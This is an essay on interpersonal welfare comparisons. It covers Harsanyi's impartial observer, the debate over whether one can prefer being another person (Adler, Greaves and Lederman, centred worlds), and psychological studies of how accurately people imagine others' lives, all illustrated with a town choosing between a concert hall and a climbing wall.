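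Informed preferences are harder to discover than actual ones, and Harsanyi suggested inferring them from what knowledgeable people want. If most people who have experienced a benefit value it highly, someone with no interest in it would probably value it too if he were better informed, unless something prevents him from enjoying it. This inference is risky, because a music lover could use the same reasoning to argue that Ben would want the concert hall if he knew more about music.

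Harsanyi's reply to a different objection suggests how to resist this argument. The philosopher James Griffin described a man who doesn't like caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Harsanyi answered that, with full information, the man would want caviar with a trained palate but not with his present one. Similarly, the hall might be good for a Ben who had learned to enjoy concerts but bad for Ben as he is. The observer has to specify which of these positions the town's decision would produce.

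Harsanyi also excluded what he called spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to go on washing, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. He included Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass, arguing that the more pointless a preference looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. Greaves and Lederman deny that a preference-satisfaction theory may exclude counting grass because it is objectively worthless, since the theory would then rely on some other standard of value. Harsanyi's stated test is mental health, but someone has to judge which preferences are pointless, and here that seems to be the observer.

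Malicious preferences pose a different problem, because they may be well informed. Suppose that 2 of the 9 points Ben gets from the climbing wall come from his pleasure at Ana's disappointment. Without those 2 points, the wall's total falls from 12 to 10, below the hall's 11. Harsanyi would leave them out, as he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. He argued that our duties to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards Ben can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Ana. But he admitted that utilitarians still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

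Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences when adding up people's utilities, so he could still allow that satisfying Ben's malice makes Ben better off. But an observer who imagines an equal chance of being Ana or Ben has no separate adding-up stage at which to exclude them. If being Ben includes enjoying his malice, the observer has a selfish reason to want it satisfied. To avoid this, the observer has to change the description of Ben's position, which means no longer fully accepting Ben's preferences.

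Preferences about other people's lives can cause problems even when they aren't malicious. Sen and Williams imagine Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. They argue that his weaker wish, about his own reading, may deserve more weight, since he has a right to decide what he reads but not what B reads. In his later paper, Harsanyi excluded all such "external" preferences from social utility. The economist Peter Hammond proposed revising people's utilities to take account of rights, but acknowledged that the result "may bear little relation to individual preferences". If so, the observer is no longer recognisably following the acceptance principle.

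The remaining hard case is a preference adapted to bad circumstances. Sen and Williams note that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience that would lead them to want it. Harsanyi can deal with some of these cases. Information might change the mind of someone who lacks experience, and someone in a suitable state of mind might not keep a preference that comes from fear.

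But Harsanyi also held that people's informed preferences still differ because of their life experiences and the social influences on them. He described how a drive weakens when acting on it leads to frustration. He thought this usually benefits us, but it could teach people to stop wanting what others refuse to let them have. Suppose Ben dislikes concert halls because the ones he knew as a child turned his family away. Otherwise he would have given the town's hall 6 instead of 2, and it would have won by 15 to 12. An observer who accepts Ben's actual 2 lets his exclusion from earlier halls count against building this one. If the description of Ben's position includes the causes of his tastes, the observer will know about the exclusion but must still use the 2 under the acceptance principle.

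## Whether a person can prefer to be someone else

Suppose Ana says, "I would rather be Ben with the climbing wall than Ana with the concert hall." The town's observer is indifferent between these positions, since both score 9, but Ana may not be. Her sentence is ordinary English, and Greaves and Lederman point out that a similar one, "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus," is as acceptable as a remark about which bicycle John would rather ride. It is less clear what Ana's preference is about, because she and Ben are different people and nothing that could happen to her would make her Ben. If she prefers something impossible, her preference may have no more content than a preference for round squares over round triangles.

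### A preference for the impossible

On the simplest reading, Ana compares a state of affairs in which Ana is Ben and has a climbing wall with one in which Ana is Ana and has a concert hall. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, attacks this reading with the example of Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980 who has to compare two lives. In one, Cleopatra is rich and powerful until the Romans imprison her for life. In the other, Shakespeare is ugly and short of money but happily married, and writes *Hamlet*.

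Sue could have been richer, or a monarch, or a man. But Adler thinks she couldn't have been born in the first century BC, because the rough time of someone's birth is plausibly an essential property, one the person could not have lacked. If so, she also couldn't have ruled Ptolemaic Egypt or married Anne Hathaway, Shakespeare's wife. Ana and Ben may be the same age, but the argument still works as long as Ben has some property that Ana could not have had, such as his DNA.

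Ana could try leaving those properties out and imagining herself with everything else about Ben. But the missing properties might affect how well Ben's life goes. If a person's psychological history is essential to them, as some philosophers believe, she would have to leave out most of what makes his life good or bad.

She could instead compare only how the two lives feel from the inside. Adler objects with the imagined case of "Fakespeare", who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including the belief that his plays are great, but whose plays are junk. A hedonist would say the two men are equally well off. Adler thinks Shakespeare is much better off, and a preference-satisfaction theorist should usually agree, since playwrights tend to want their plays to be good, not just to think they are.

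Greaves and Lederman also reject the simple reading. People can want something impossible if they don't realise it's impossible, but Ana knows she isn't Ben. If asked to rank "Ana is Ben and has a climbing wall", she could reasonably reply that she doesn't understand it well enough to do so.

### Rothenberg's objection

Harsanyi's observer imagines living another person's life and, as Gandjour (2024) puts it in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, "completely takes over" that person's preferences. In 1961 the economist Jerome Rothenberg objected that if the observer really enters the other person's state of mind, the observer is no longer the one making the judgement.

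An observer who became Ben completely would like the climbing wall and dislike the concert hall. If the same observer then became Ana, they would have the opposite ranking and no memory of having been Ben. The town would still have only the two separate rankings it started with. Some part of the observer has to remain to compare the two positions, but if too much remains, the observer's own tastes may influence the result.

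Mongin finds the objection thought-provoking but says that its force depends on a detailed conception of personal identity. The objection also seems to assume that one must be in a state of mind to take account of it. But a sober person can decide whether they would rather be drunk or asleep without being either. Likewise, the observer needs to know what Ben wants and how much he wants it, but may not need to want it too.

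Harsanyi describes positions causally, including the influences that shaped a person's tastes. As Mongin reads him, the observer can therefore use psychological laws to work out what they would prefer under Ana's influences or Ben's, without entering anyone's mind or becoming anyone else. These preferences plainly belong to the observer, so Mongin thinks Harsanyi can avoid the metaphysics of identity altogether.

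Adler thinks Mongin's proposal also leaves out things that matter to welfare. Suppose Ben has a mild health problem that he would rather not have but that doesn't influence his preferences. An observer who takes on only what influences Ben's preferences would ignore the problem, although Ben is worse off for having it. One could add Ben's health to the description, along with anything else that matters to his welfare, but then the identity question returns for any feature of Ben's life that the observer could not have had. Harsanyi avoided this by stipulating that positions contain only attributes that anyone could have, but it isn't obvious that everything relevant to welfare meets that condition.

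### Judging who is better off

Adler's own solution is to replace imagining being another person with concern for that person. To compare two situations for one person, observers should care about that person alone and ask which outcome they themselves would then prefer. Sue can ask, out of concern for Cleopatra, whether she would prefer Cleopatra to die of a snakebite after her defeat or to live on in a Roman prison. Both outcomes are possible, and neither includes Sue. If the person is Sue herself, this concern amounts to ordinary self-interest.

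Nobody can care only about Ana and only about Ben at the same moment, so for comparisons between two people Adler instead has the observer judge which of them is better off. On his account, Ana's sentence should express her belief that Ben with the climbing wall is better off than she is with the concert hall.

Adler's second reason for this change is that people can prefer a position for reasons unrelated to the welfare of the person in it. He imagines a society of five people with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. An observer who cares equally about everyone may be indifferent between being the poorest and being the richest, since the same five incomes exist either way. An observer who thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment may prefer being a wrongdoer who goes to prison to being one who escapes. Neither preference shows who is better off, whereas a judgement about welfare at least concerns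 that question.

The drawback of Adler's account is that preferences no longer explain comparisons of welfare. Greaves and Lederman say that accepting the proposal would be "to give up the game", since the aim was to base these comparisons on preferences of some kind. If Ana believes that Ben is better off, something has to make her belief true or false, and on Adler's account no one's preferences do so.

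A defender might reply that preferring something is just believing it to be better. But if one outcome is better for Bethan than another exactly when she prefers it, and preferring it is just believing that it is better for her, then the better outcome for her is whichever one she believes is better for her. Greaves and Lederman allow that some things may work this way, and that being cool may just consist in others thinking you are cool. Welfare seems different, because we can be wrong about what is good for us.

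This objection matters less to someone who already has another theory of welfare. Adler treats a suitably informed observer's judgement as evidence about who is better off, and agreement among all such observers as substantial evidence and perhaps a guarantee. A hedonist could accept most of that, but it doesn't help the preference-satisfaction theorist, who had hoped to compare people's welfare without any other account of what welfare is.

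### Learning who one is

Voorhoeve (2013), in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's earlier book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, suggests that the thought experiment doesn't require anyone to become someone else. In his version, Zelda has temporarily lost all knowledge of who she is, along with her ordinary preferences, and has only her extended preferences to judge by. She has been either Arthur, an Epicurean philosopher, or Bob, a Lutheran preacher, all along, and she asks herself which she would rather learn she is before she finds out. Ana can treat her own sentence the same way, by asking what news she would hope for if she woke up not knowing whether she was Ana or Ben.

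Whether this works depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that continuity of body and brain is enough. If he is right, the amnesiac already has Arthur's body or Bob's but doesn't know which, so nobody has to imagine anything impossible.

David Lewis held that people existing at different times are the same person only if they are sufficiently similar in memories, beliefs, values and aims. Zelda has no memories or ordinary preferences while the amnesia lasts. Her extended preferences reflect some view of how to live, and an Epicurean's view differs sharply from a Lutheran's. She may therefore be too unlike Arthur, Bob or both to be the same person. Parfit thought that these psychological connections may not be necessary for identity but are what matters in survival. On his view, Zelda could turn out to be Bob and still have little self-interested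 reason to care what happens to him. Voorhoeve concludes that if psychological connections matter to identity or to self-concern, Adler was right to reject self-interested choice from behind a veil of ignorance.

So Voorhoeve's account gives Ana's preference a clear meaning on some theories of personal identity but not on others, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Greaves and Lederman think he exaggerates the danger. They find it implausible that staying the same person requires so much similarity. They also point out that the amnesiac can have preferences without knowing what they are. She might have had all of Bob's values throughout and lost only her awareness of them.

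Adler separately objects that an amnesiac can't check where her preferences came from. The preferences that count towards welfare should be well informed, and this includes knowing their origins, because someone who learns that a preference results from indoctrination, or from getting used to bad circumstances, may want to revise it. If Ana's view of Ben's life depends on something her parents indoctrinated her to believe, forgetting her parents makes their influence harder to detect.

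### Heimson and Hume

Greaves and Lederman argue that Ana doesn't need amnesia. They begin with a puzzle about belief from the philosopher John Perry, who described noticing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, without realising that it was him. Before he would straighten the sack in his cart, he had to realise that he himself was making a mess, not just that John Perry was.

Lewis discussed a madman called Heimson, who believes that he himself is David Hume, though he may know that Heimson isn't Hume. Philosophers call a belief about oneself, thought of as oneself, a belief *de se*. A belief *de re* is about a particular person or thing, which may happen to be oneself.

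One standard way to represent a belief is by the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which it is true. This doesn't capture Heimson's delusion that he is Hume. The set of worlds in which Heimson is Hume is empty, and the set in which Hume is Hume doesn't describe a delusion, because it includes every world in which Hume exists. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, proposed that the objects of belief are properties, which can do everything sets of worlds can and also handle cases in which those sets fail. On this view, Heimson wrongly takes himself to have the property of being Hume.

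We can represent properties by centred worlds. A centred world is a pair (w, i), where w is a possible world and i, its centre, is a person in it. A belief then corresponds to the set of pairs that fit it:

| What Heimson believes | Which pairs (w, i) fit |
|---|---|
| Hume was born in Edinburgh | Those in which Hume was born in Edinburgh in w, whoever i is |
| I was born in Edinburgh | Those in which i was born in Edinburgh in w |
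| I am Hume | Those in which i is Hume |

The pairs in the last row contain nothing impossible. They are worlds in which Hume lives his life, with Hume marked as the centre.

Greaves and Lederman treat preferences as rankings of centred worlds. When Ana says she would rather be Ben with the climbing wall, she ranks the pair (z, Ben) above the pair (x, Ana). In both worlds Ana and Ben are different people, as they are now. The six entries in the town's table are pairs of this kind, provided that each project stands for a complete world, including everyone's preferences. Ana's everyday preference for the hall over the footpath ranks (x, Ana) above (y, Ana). Ordinary preferences are therefore extended preferences in which the person at the centre stays the same.

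Ana can have all these preferences while knowing that she is Ana, because a person can prefer that something were so while knowing that it isn't. A sick woman who knows she won't recover can't coherently believe that she will, but she can still prefer to recover.

Greaves and Lederman argue that there is no harmful circularity in ranking worlds that already include facts about how people rank them. They compare this to standard models of belief, where each possible world includes what everyone there believes, and this causes no problems.

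Centred worlds may also help with changes of taste within one life. If Ana comes to love climbing at fifty, the preference-satisfaction theorist has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences determine how well her life has gone. Greaves and Lederman suggest treating Ana before and after the change as two centres. Comparing her earlier and later welfare would then be like comparing Ana's with Ben's, and one could combine the results into a measure of her whole life. This would work only if comparisons between different people's welfare also worked.

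Lewis's theory is controversial. Some philosophers deny that beliefs about oneself need special contents, and others complain that he never explained what it is to ascribe a property to oneself. Jackson and Stoljar, in *Understanding self-ascription*, reply that this complaint arises from his account of beliefs *de re*, but that his account of beliefs *de se* is the central one. Greaves and Lederman don't insist on centred worlds, which one of them doubts are the best treatment of such cases. Their main argument is that Heimson clearly has a belief about who he is, so some account of it must be correct, and that account should also work for preferences about who one is. This argument seems persuasive and doesn't depend on any theory of personal identity.

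Centred worlds also allow distinctions that seem to have nothing to do with welfare. Two lives could be alike in every quality and differ only in that one is Ana's and the other is Mary's, yet a ranking of centred worlds could place one above the other. Greaves and Lederman say that a theorist can rule this out by stipulation, or replace centred worlds with very detailed descriptions of ways for a life to go.

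Adler rejects a similar approach. He argues that if Sue knows who she is, she can only treat "I am Cleopatra" as make-believe, and that preferences about fiction are a poor guide to welfare. Sue would rather live contentedly as an accountant until she is 80 than become a drug addict and die violently at 50, just after resolving to quit, though she might prefer the addict's life as a story. But this example seems to show that Sue can rank lives for the wrong reasons, which is also true of ordinary preferences. Preference-satisfaction theorists already set aside Ana's wish to give to charity, and they can set aside Sue's taste for drama too. It is harder to say which of Ana's reasons for wanting to be Ben are self-regarding, because the self whose interests are at stake would be Ben. Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences make sense but face a trilemma as a basis for comparing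 welfare.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Some economists define a preference as a disposition to choose. Ana will never have to choose between being herself and being Ben, so on this definition she may have no preference between them. Greaves and Lederman reply that preference-satisfaction theorists use "preference" in its everyday sense, for an attitude that often leads to choices but does not have to.

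Arrow gives the example of a sick person who would prefer to be well. If a treatment existed, we could test this preference by asking whether the patient would pay for it, but the patient has the preference even if no treatment exists. Arrow adds that economists already think of a person's preferences as settled before anyone knows which options are available, so it isn't strange to include unavailable ones. He extends this to abilities and tastes. He counts the ability to enjoy wine and tell good from bad as one of a person's goods, along with the wine itself. We can't give someone that ability as we can a bottle, but a person can prefer to have it without being able to choose it.

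The sick person's case is easier than Ana's, though, because a cured patient is still the same person. We can describe the choice that would reveal the patient's preference, even if nobody can offer it, but we can't describe a treatment that would turn Ana into Ben. Arrow can make the two cases more alike by treating a person as a list of qualities. He quotes Blaise Pascal, who argued that we never love a person, only qualities, because someone who loves a woman for her beauty will stop loving her if smallpox destroys it but leaves her alive. If being Ben is just having Ben's qualities, Ana can think about acquiring them much as the patient thinks about becoming healthy.

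Arrow was uneasy about reducing a person to a list of qualities. He wrote that it denies their individuality in a deep sense, though he admitted he could not express the point well and was not sure he would defend it. He thought some such feeling explained his reluctance to go beyond purely ordinal preferences. Greaves and Lederman can avoid the reduction, because they don't think a preference has to correspond to a choice, even an imaginary one. Harsanyi's causal description, by contrast, doesn't remove the difficulty about choice. Mongin notes that the observer's considered preferences still concern states of affairs that cannot be chosen, which clearly departs from the theory that choices reveal preferences.

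The departure makes the observer's numbers harder to check. The town could check Ana's own utility for the footpath by offering her a gamble between the concert hall and the climbing wall. But the observer's table also depends on gambles between being Ana and being Ben. Nobody can offer those, so the only evidence is what the observer reports after thinking about the two lives.

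## How accurately people imagine other people's lives

Even if Ana's preference for being Ben makes sense, she may be mistaken about his life. Researchers can test some of the beliefs she relies on, such as those about what Ben likes, how he feels from day to day, and how she would feel in his circumstances. No experiment can directly test whether she is right to prefer his position to hers, because researchers have no independent answer to compare hers with.

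### Imagining and asking

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) found across 25 experiments that telling people to imagine themselves in another person's place didn't help them judge that person more accurately. The researchers described experiments of this kind to 336 people online, and about two thirds predicted that participants who followed this advice would judge others more accurately than participants who got no instructions.

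In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photograph of a face or trying to tell real smiles from fake ones. Those who imagined being the other person worked more slowly and reported trying harder to take that person's perspective, but they were about a quarter of a standard deviation less accurate. The drop wasn't very consistent, and in one of the three smile experiments they were more accurate. In nine more experiments, participants mostly predicted the opinions and tastes of romantic partners or of strangers they had just talked to. Imagining being the other person made them slightly less accurate on one measure and made no clear difference on two others.

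In one test, participants knew that somebody had moved a girl's violin while she was out and had to guess where she would look for it. Imagining being the girl made them less likely to assume that she knew what they knew. So imagining oneself in another person's place can reduce self-centred errors, but accuracy also depends on what people replace their own view with. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that they agreed, because couples tend to be alike.

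Participants who weren't told to imagine being the other person could still do so, and many probably did. The experiments therefore show that the instruction doesn't improve accuracy, but they don't show that imagination is useless.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and the partner answered in words, not numbers.

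| What the predictor did | Average error (scale points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

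Asking helped only with the half of the statements that a couple had discussed. On the other half, people who had asked did no better than those who had used any strategy they liked. The questionnaire's items were meant to be unrelated, so one answer gave little clue to the next. All the groups greatly overestimated their scores, and the least accurate group was about as confident as the rest. So an observer's confidence about having understood Ben gives the town very little evidence that the observer is right.

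People are also worse at predicting the opinions of those who disagree with them. *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 142 Americans learned one opinion of a real survey respondent and predicted that person's answer to a related statement, choosing from five options. They were exactly right 44% of the time when they shared the opinion they had learned and 38% when they didn't. Their average confidence was above 70 out of 100 in both cases.

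Correcting some of these mistakes made participants less confident about other respondents but no more accurate. In the second experiment, 90 participants learned which of their own predictions were wrong and could revise them, and they improved both for people they agreed with and for people they didn't. Some improvement was inevitable, since knowing that an answer is wrong leaves only four options, but the contrast suggests that an observer who wants to understand Ben needs information about Ben himself, and that practice on people who share his views may not be enough.

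### Projecting one's own state

Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, present evidence that people usually judge others' feelings as Smith described, by imagining themselves in the same situation. They asked students what three hikers, lost in Alaska without food, must have thought and felt, and 79% mentioned imagining themselves in the hikers' situation. In a later study, men reported doing the same for a woman whose son nearly died at birth, and women reported doing so for a man with testicular cancer. About half the participants recalled a similar experience of their own, though some of these were only loosely similar, such as having flu or a boyfriend who cheated.

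This method works only if people know how they themselves would react, and often they don't. Van Boven and Loewenstein stopped people at a campus gym and asked whether hikers lost without food or water would suffer more from hunger or from thirst. Of those about to exercise, 57% said thirst, compared with 88% of those who had just finished. Both groups were asked about the same hikers, so the difference must have come from the people answering. Their answers about the hikers closely followed their answers about themselves, and after accounting for the answers about themselves, a statistical analysis found no separate effect of their own thirst. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, tried to replicate this kind of result and found more projection when they made people thirsty and left them thirsty.

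People make similar errors when they estimate what something is worth to someone else. In two studies described by Van Boven and colleagues, researchers gave some participants a coffee mug. The owners wanted $5.78 on average to part with it, but participants without a mug guessed that owners would want $4.18. Those participants would pay only $1.69 for a mug, but the owners guessed they would pay $3.30. Estimating these values is closer to the observer's task than guessing someone's opinions, because it concerns the size of a gain or loss. Suppose the town already had a concert hall and wanted to replace it with a climbing wall. Residents who never went to concerts would probably underestimate what Ana stood to lose, while Ana might overestimate what the hall was worth to Ben.

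Having been in another person's situation does not necessarily make an observer more accurate. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study in which new mothers felt more empathy for other new mothers than women without children did, but were no better at working out what those mothers were thinking. Experience can even make people less accurate. In another study, participants who had copied out a joke five times found it less funny than those who had copied it once, and also thought that other people would find it less funny on first hearing.

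### Life with a serious illness

These errors matter in health policy, where healthy officials often decide how to divide money between patients with different conditions. In a 1978 study, people on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. It was unclear whether the healthy people had overestimated the harm or the patients had overstated how well they were doing.

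Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, followed 49 patients whose kidneys had failed. A machine filtered their blood for about three hours at a time, usually three times a week. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a small computer that beeped at random times of day and asked about their mood just before the beep, from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Faulty memory or a general wish to seem cheerful could therefore have little effect on the answers.

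| Average mood, from 2 to −2 | Patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The small difference between the two groups' reported moods could easily be due to chance. But healthy people imagined that their average mood on dialysis would be unpleasant, while the patients' mood was clearly pleasant. The healthy people also remembered their own week as worse than they had reported at the time, which may explain a little of the gap. Only about a third of the patients the researchers approached agreed to take part, so the sample could have been unusually cheerful. However, many who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average was 0.74.

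The patients were also mistaken in thinking they would have been much happier if they had never been ill, since healthy people's mood was hardly better than their own. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have imagined the pleasure of getting well instead of the ordinary mood of someone who has always been well.

Ratings of 0.70 and 0.83 may not reflect nearly the same feelings, because a patient whose standards have dropped might call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call only "slightly pleasant". Ruling this out requires comparing feelings between people, which is what the observer was supposed to help with. Riis and colleagues doubt that standards shifted much, because other studies found the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings even with more precisely defined scales. This makes their reading plausible, but a sceptic about comparisons would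 say they have assumed that people with similar answers have similar feelings, much as Harsanyi assumed that people react alike once one allows for differences in taste and upbringing.

Mood also differs from preference. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, separate how people's lives feel from the utility that guides their decisions. A dialysis patient can be in a good mood most of the time and still badly want working kidneys, perhaps to travel or keep a demanding job. For a hedonist, the reported moods nearly settle how well off the patient is. An observer who follows the patient's own preferences has to give weight to the wish for a cure, but also has to ask how much of that wish depends on the patient's mistaken forecast of 1.16.

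### Experiences nobody can know in advance

Better information might reduce all these errors, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that it is sometimes unavailable. A person can learn what a durian tastes like only by tasting one. Having a child may likewise be impossible to know without doing it, and it may also change what a person cares about. If so, people deciding whether to become parents can't work out in advance what parenthood would be like for them or how much they would value it. They then can't follow the usual advice to choose the option with the highest expected utility, at least if the utilities are meant to reflect what each life would be like from the inside.

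Ana seems to be in a worse position than the prospective parent. She has never been Ben, and being Ben would involve caring about different things.

Elizabeth Harman replied that we can know an experience would be good for us without knowing what it is like, by relying on what other people tell us and on how their lives turn out. Richard Pettigrew proposed treating unknown utilities like any other unknown fact. If Ana thinks it equally likely that the climbing wall is worth 7, 9 or 11 to Ben, she can use the average, 9, even if she has no idea what he enjoys about climbing.

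Paul answers that someone who decided in this way whether to have a child would be setting aside their own point of view in one of the most personal decisions they will ever make. She adds that statistics about other parents may not fit the person deciding. The first objection carries little weight for the observer, who isn't planning their own life and is supposed to set their own outlook aside. The worry about statistics still applies, because a survey of climbers could be wrong about Ben.

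The dialysis study gives some support to both sides. Healthy people failed badly at imagining an experience they had never had. But nearly all of the gap was in one direction, so someone who knew of the study could correct for it without having been on dialysis. The patients, most of whom had presumably once been healthy, still overestimated how happy good health would make them, so having had an experience evidently doesn't guarantee that one can imagine it accurately later.

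### Choosing without knowing one's place

Other experiments have asked people to choose from something like the impartial observer's position. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups of students agree on a rule for distributing income before they knew which income they would get. The groups could maximise the lowest income, the average income, or the average subject to either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. The researchers then assigned incomes at random and paid the students accordingly. Most groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income, the option closest to Rawls's difference principle.

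More recent experiments have used moral dilemmas. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, first asked participants what they would want in a dilemma if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. Participants then faced the same dilemma in its ordinary form and made more utilitarian choices than people who had skipped the first step. They were also more likely to choose the more effective charity for a real donation. Taking other people's perspectives alone did not explain the effect.

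In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people during the Covid-19 pandemic which patients should get scarce ventilators. Older participants ordinarily opposed favouring the young, but they supported it if they first considered what they would want without knowing their own age. The study had 414 participants, and a replication with 1,276 gave the same result.

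These experiments are good evidence that ignorance of one's position can reduce bias towards oneself, but they don't show whether anyone compared the affected lives correctly. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students were uncertain only about how much money they would get. Like Vickrey's chooser, they could therefore keep their own tastes and didn't have to imagine anyone else's. Their choices also reflected how much risk they were willing to take and probably their views about fairness.

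Someone can be impartial and still have the facts wrong. A person might have to divide a health budget without knowing whether they will have kidney failure or severe depression. If they share the healthy participants' picture of dialysis, they may spend too much on making dialysis more bearable and too little on depression. A whole committee might make the same mistake, so a unanimous choice behind a veil of ignorance could still leave patients with depression worse off.

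### Checking an observer's estimates

The simplest precaution is to ask the people concerned. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on judging other minds, concludes that most other ways of improving accuracy work only in very specific circumstances. The town should therefore ask Ben about the footpath before anybody tries to imagine being him. It should also ask about each project separately, because the couples' answers on one subject didn't help with the next. Ben's answers can correct his own row of the table, but the observer still has to judge how his 9 compares with Ana's 9.

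Averaging many reports is also better than relying on one. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* reports that dialysis patients have worse symptoms on treatment days and that severity can change within a day. A single interview during treatment could therefore misrepresent a patient's life. Riis and colleagues had about 40 reports from each person, spread over a week.

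Averaging across observers helps in the same way, but only with errors that differ between observers. Suppose a hundred residents who don't climb estimate what the wall is worth to Ben. If their errors are independent and typically about 3 points, the average will typically be off by about 0.3 points. But if non-climbers tend to guess 1.5 points too low, the average will be near 7.5 however many the town asks. The wall's total would then be 10.5 instead of 12, and the concert hall would win with 11.

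The town can find errors of this kind by comparing observers whose own circumstances differ. A lost hiker's thirst doesn't depend on whether the person estimating it has just exercised, so a difference between answers given before and after exercise reveals a bias, even if nobody can ask the hiker. The town could likewise compare estimates from climbers and non-climbers, or from people who would use the concert hall and people who wouldn't. If the two groups disagree, at least one is wrong, and Ben's own answers may show which. Agreement is less informative because both groups may share the same mistake, as the patients and the healthy participants did when they all expected kidney disease to make a large difference to mood.

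## Whether informed observers must agree

Two observers who know everything about Ana and Ben might still disagree about which of them they would rather be. Suppose Clara and David, two other residents, both understand what the footpath would be like for each of their neighbours. Clara would rather be Ana with the footpath, and David would rather be Ben with it. On the preference-satisfaction theory, Clara's preference shows at most that Ana's life would be better for Clara, and David's shows at most that Ben's life would be better for David. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, points out that we can't infer from either preference whether Ana or Ben is better off, unless different people's extended preferences coincide.

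The acceptance principle doesn't prevent this kind of disagreement. Clara could halve all of Ben's numbers, like the music lover in the earlier example, while David leaves them unchanged. Mongin therefore treats uniformity, the assumption that all observers have the same extended preferences, as a separate axiom that Harsanyi needs and has to defend.

### The similarity postulate

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, holds that anyone who compares people's welfare by imagining being in their place relies on what he calls the similarity postulate. Under this postulate, once I have allowed for our differences in taste, education and so on, I may reasonably assume that your basic psychological reactions to any situation are much the same as mine.

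Harsanyi thought that no observation could directly confirm the postulate. He argued instead that any set of facts fits infinitely many hypotheses, so scientists always need a further standard for choosing among them, such as a preference for simpler or less arbitrary ones. He thought it arbitrary to suppose that two people have different underlying feelings if they behave identically or differ only in ways we have already allowed for.

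Harsanyi added that we rely on the same postulate when we believe that other people have feelings at all. A world in which everyone else was a mindless robot would look exactly like ours. He thought it illogical to dismiss that possibility but refuse to accept that other people get about as much satisfaction from a good dinner as we do, after allowing for differences in taste, health and need for food.

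This argument is most convincing for people who are very alike. If Ana had a twin with the same history who made all the same choices, we would need a reason to give the twin twice Ana's numbers. But Ana and Ben are not alike, and the postulate doesn't determine how large an allowance to make for their differences. Someone could double Ana's numbers and claim that years of listening to music have made her feel everything more intensely. Harsanyi similarly conceded that an outsider who can't see the appeal of a very esoteric kind of abstract art may have no way to tell whether its admirers enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. He thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, though a town choosing between a concert hall and a climbing wall may face a mild one.

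### The causal argument

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi 1955), Harsanyi had already held that comparisons become more objective as we learn more facts about the people concerned. When two people have opposite preferences, he thought, we should look for the psychological differences responsible and estimate how these affect each person's satisfaction. In a 1977 book, *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations*, he developed this idea into an argument for uniformity:

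1. Every preference has causes, such as a person's genes, education and experiences. Call the full set of causes of Ana's preferences A, and the causes of Ben's preferences B.
2. Positions can include these causes, so that an observer considers having the concert hall under influences A.
3. The psychological laws that lead from causes to preferences are the same for everyone. Anybody under influences A would have Ana's preferences.
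4. A single function F therefore gives everyone's utility. Ana's utility from the hall is F(x, A) and Ben's is F(x, B).
5. Observers who know the laws will all use F, so they will all rank the positions in the same way.

Greaves and Lederman illustrate the argument with two observers. One would rather have a life of adventure and a taste for adventure, and the other would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi would reply that the descriptions are incomplete, and that both observers would make the same choice if the descriptions included whatever produced each taste. He admitted that we know very little about the relevant laws. In practice, each of us has to use a rough estimate of F, and we should expect serious mistakes about people from very different cultures. He thought this made our comparisons unreliable but not meaningless.

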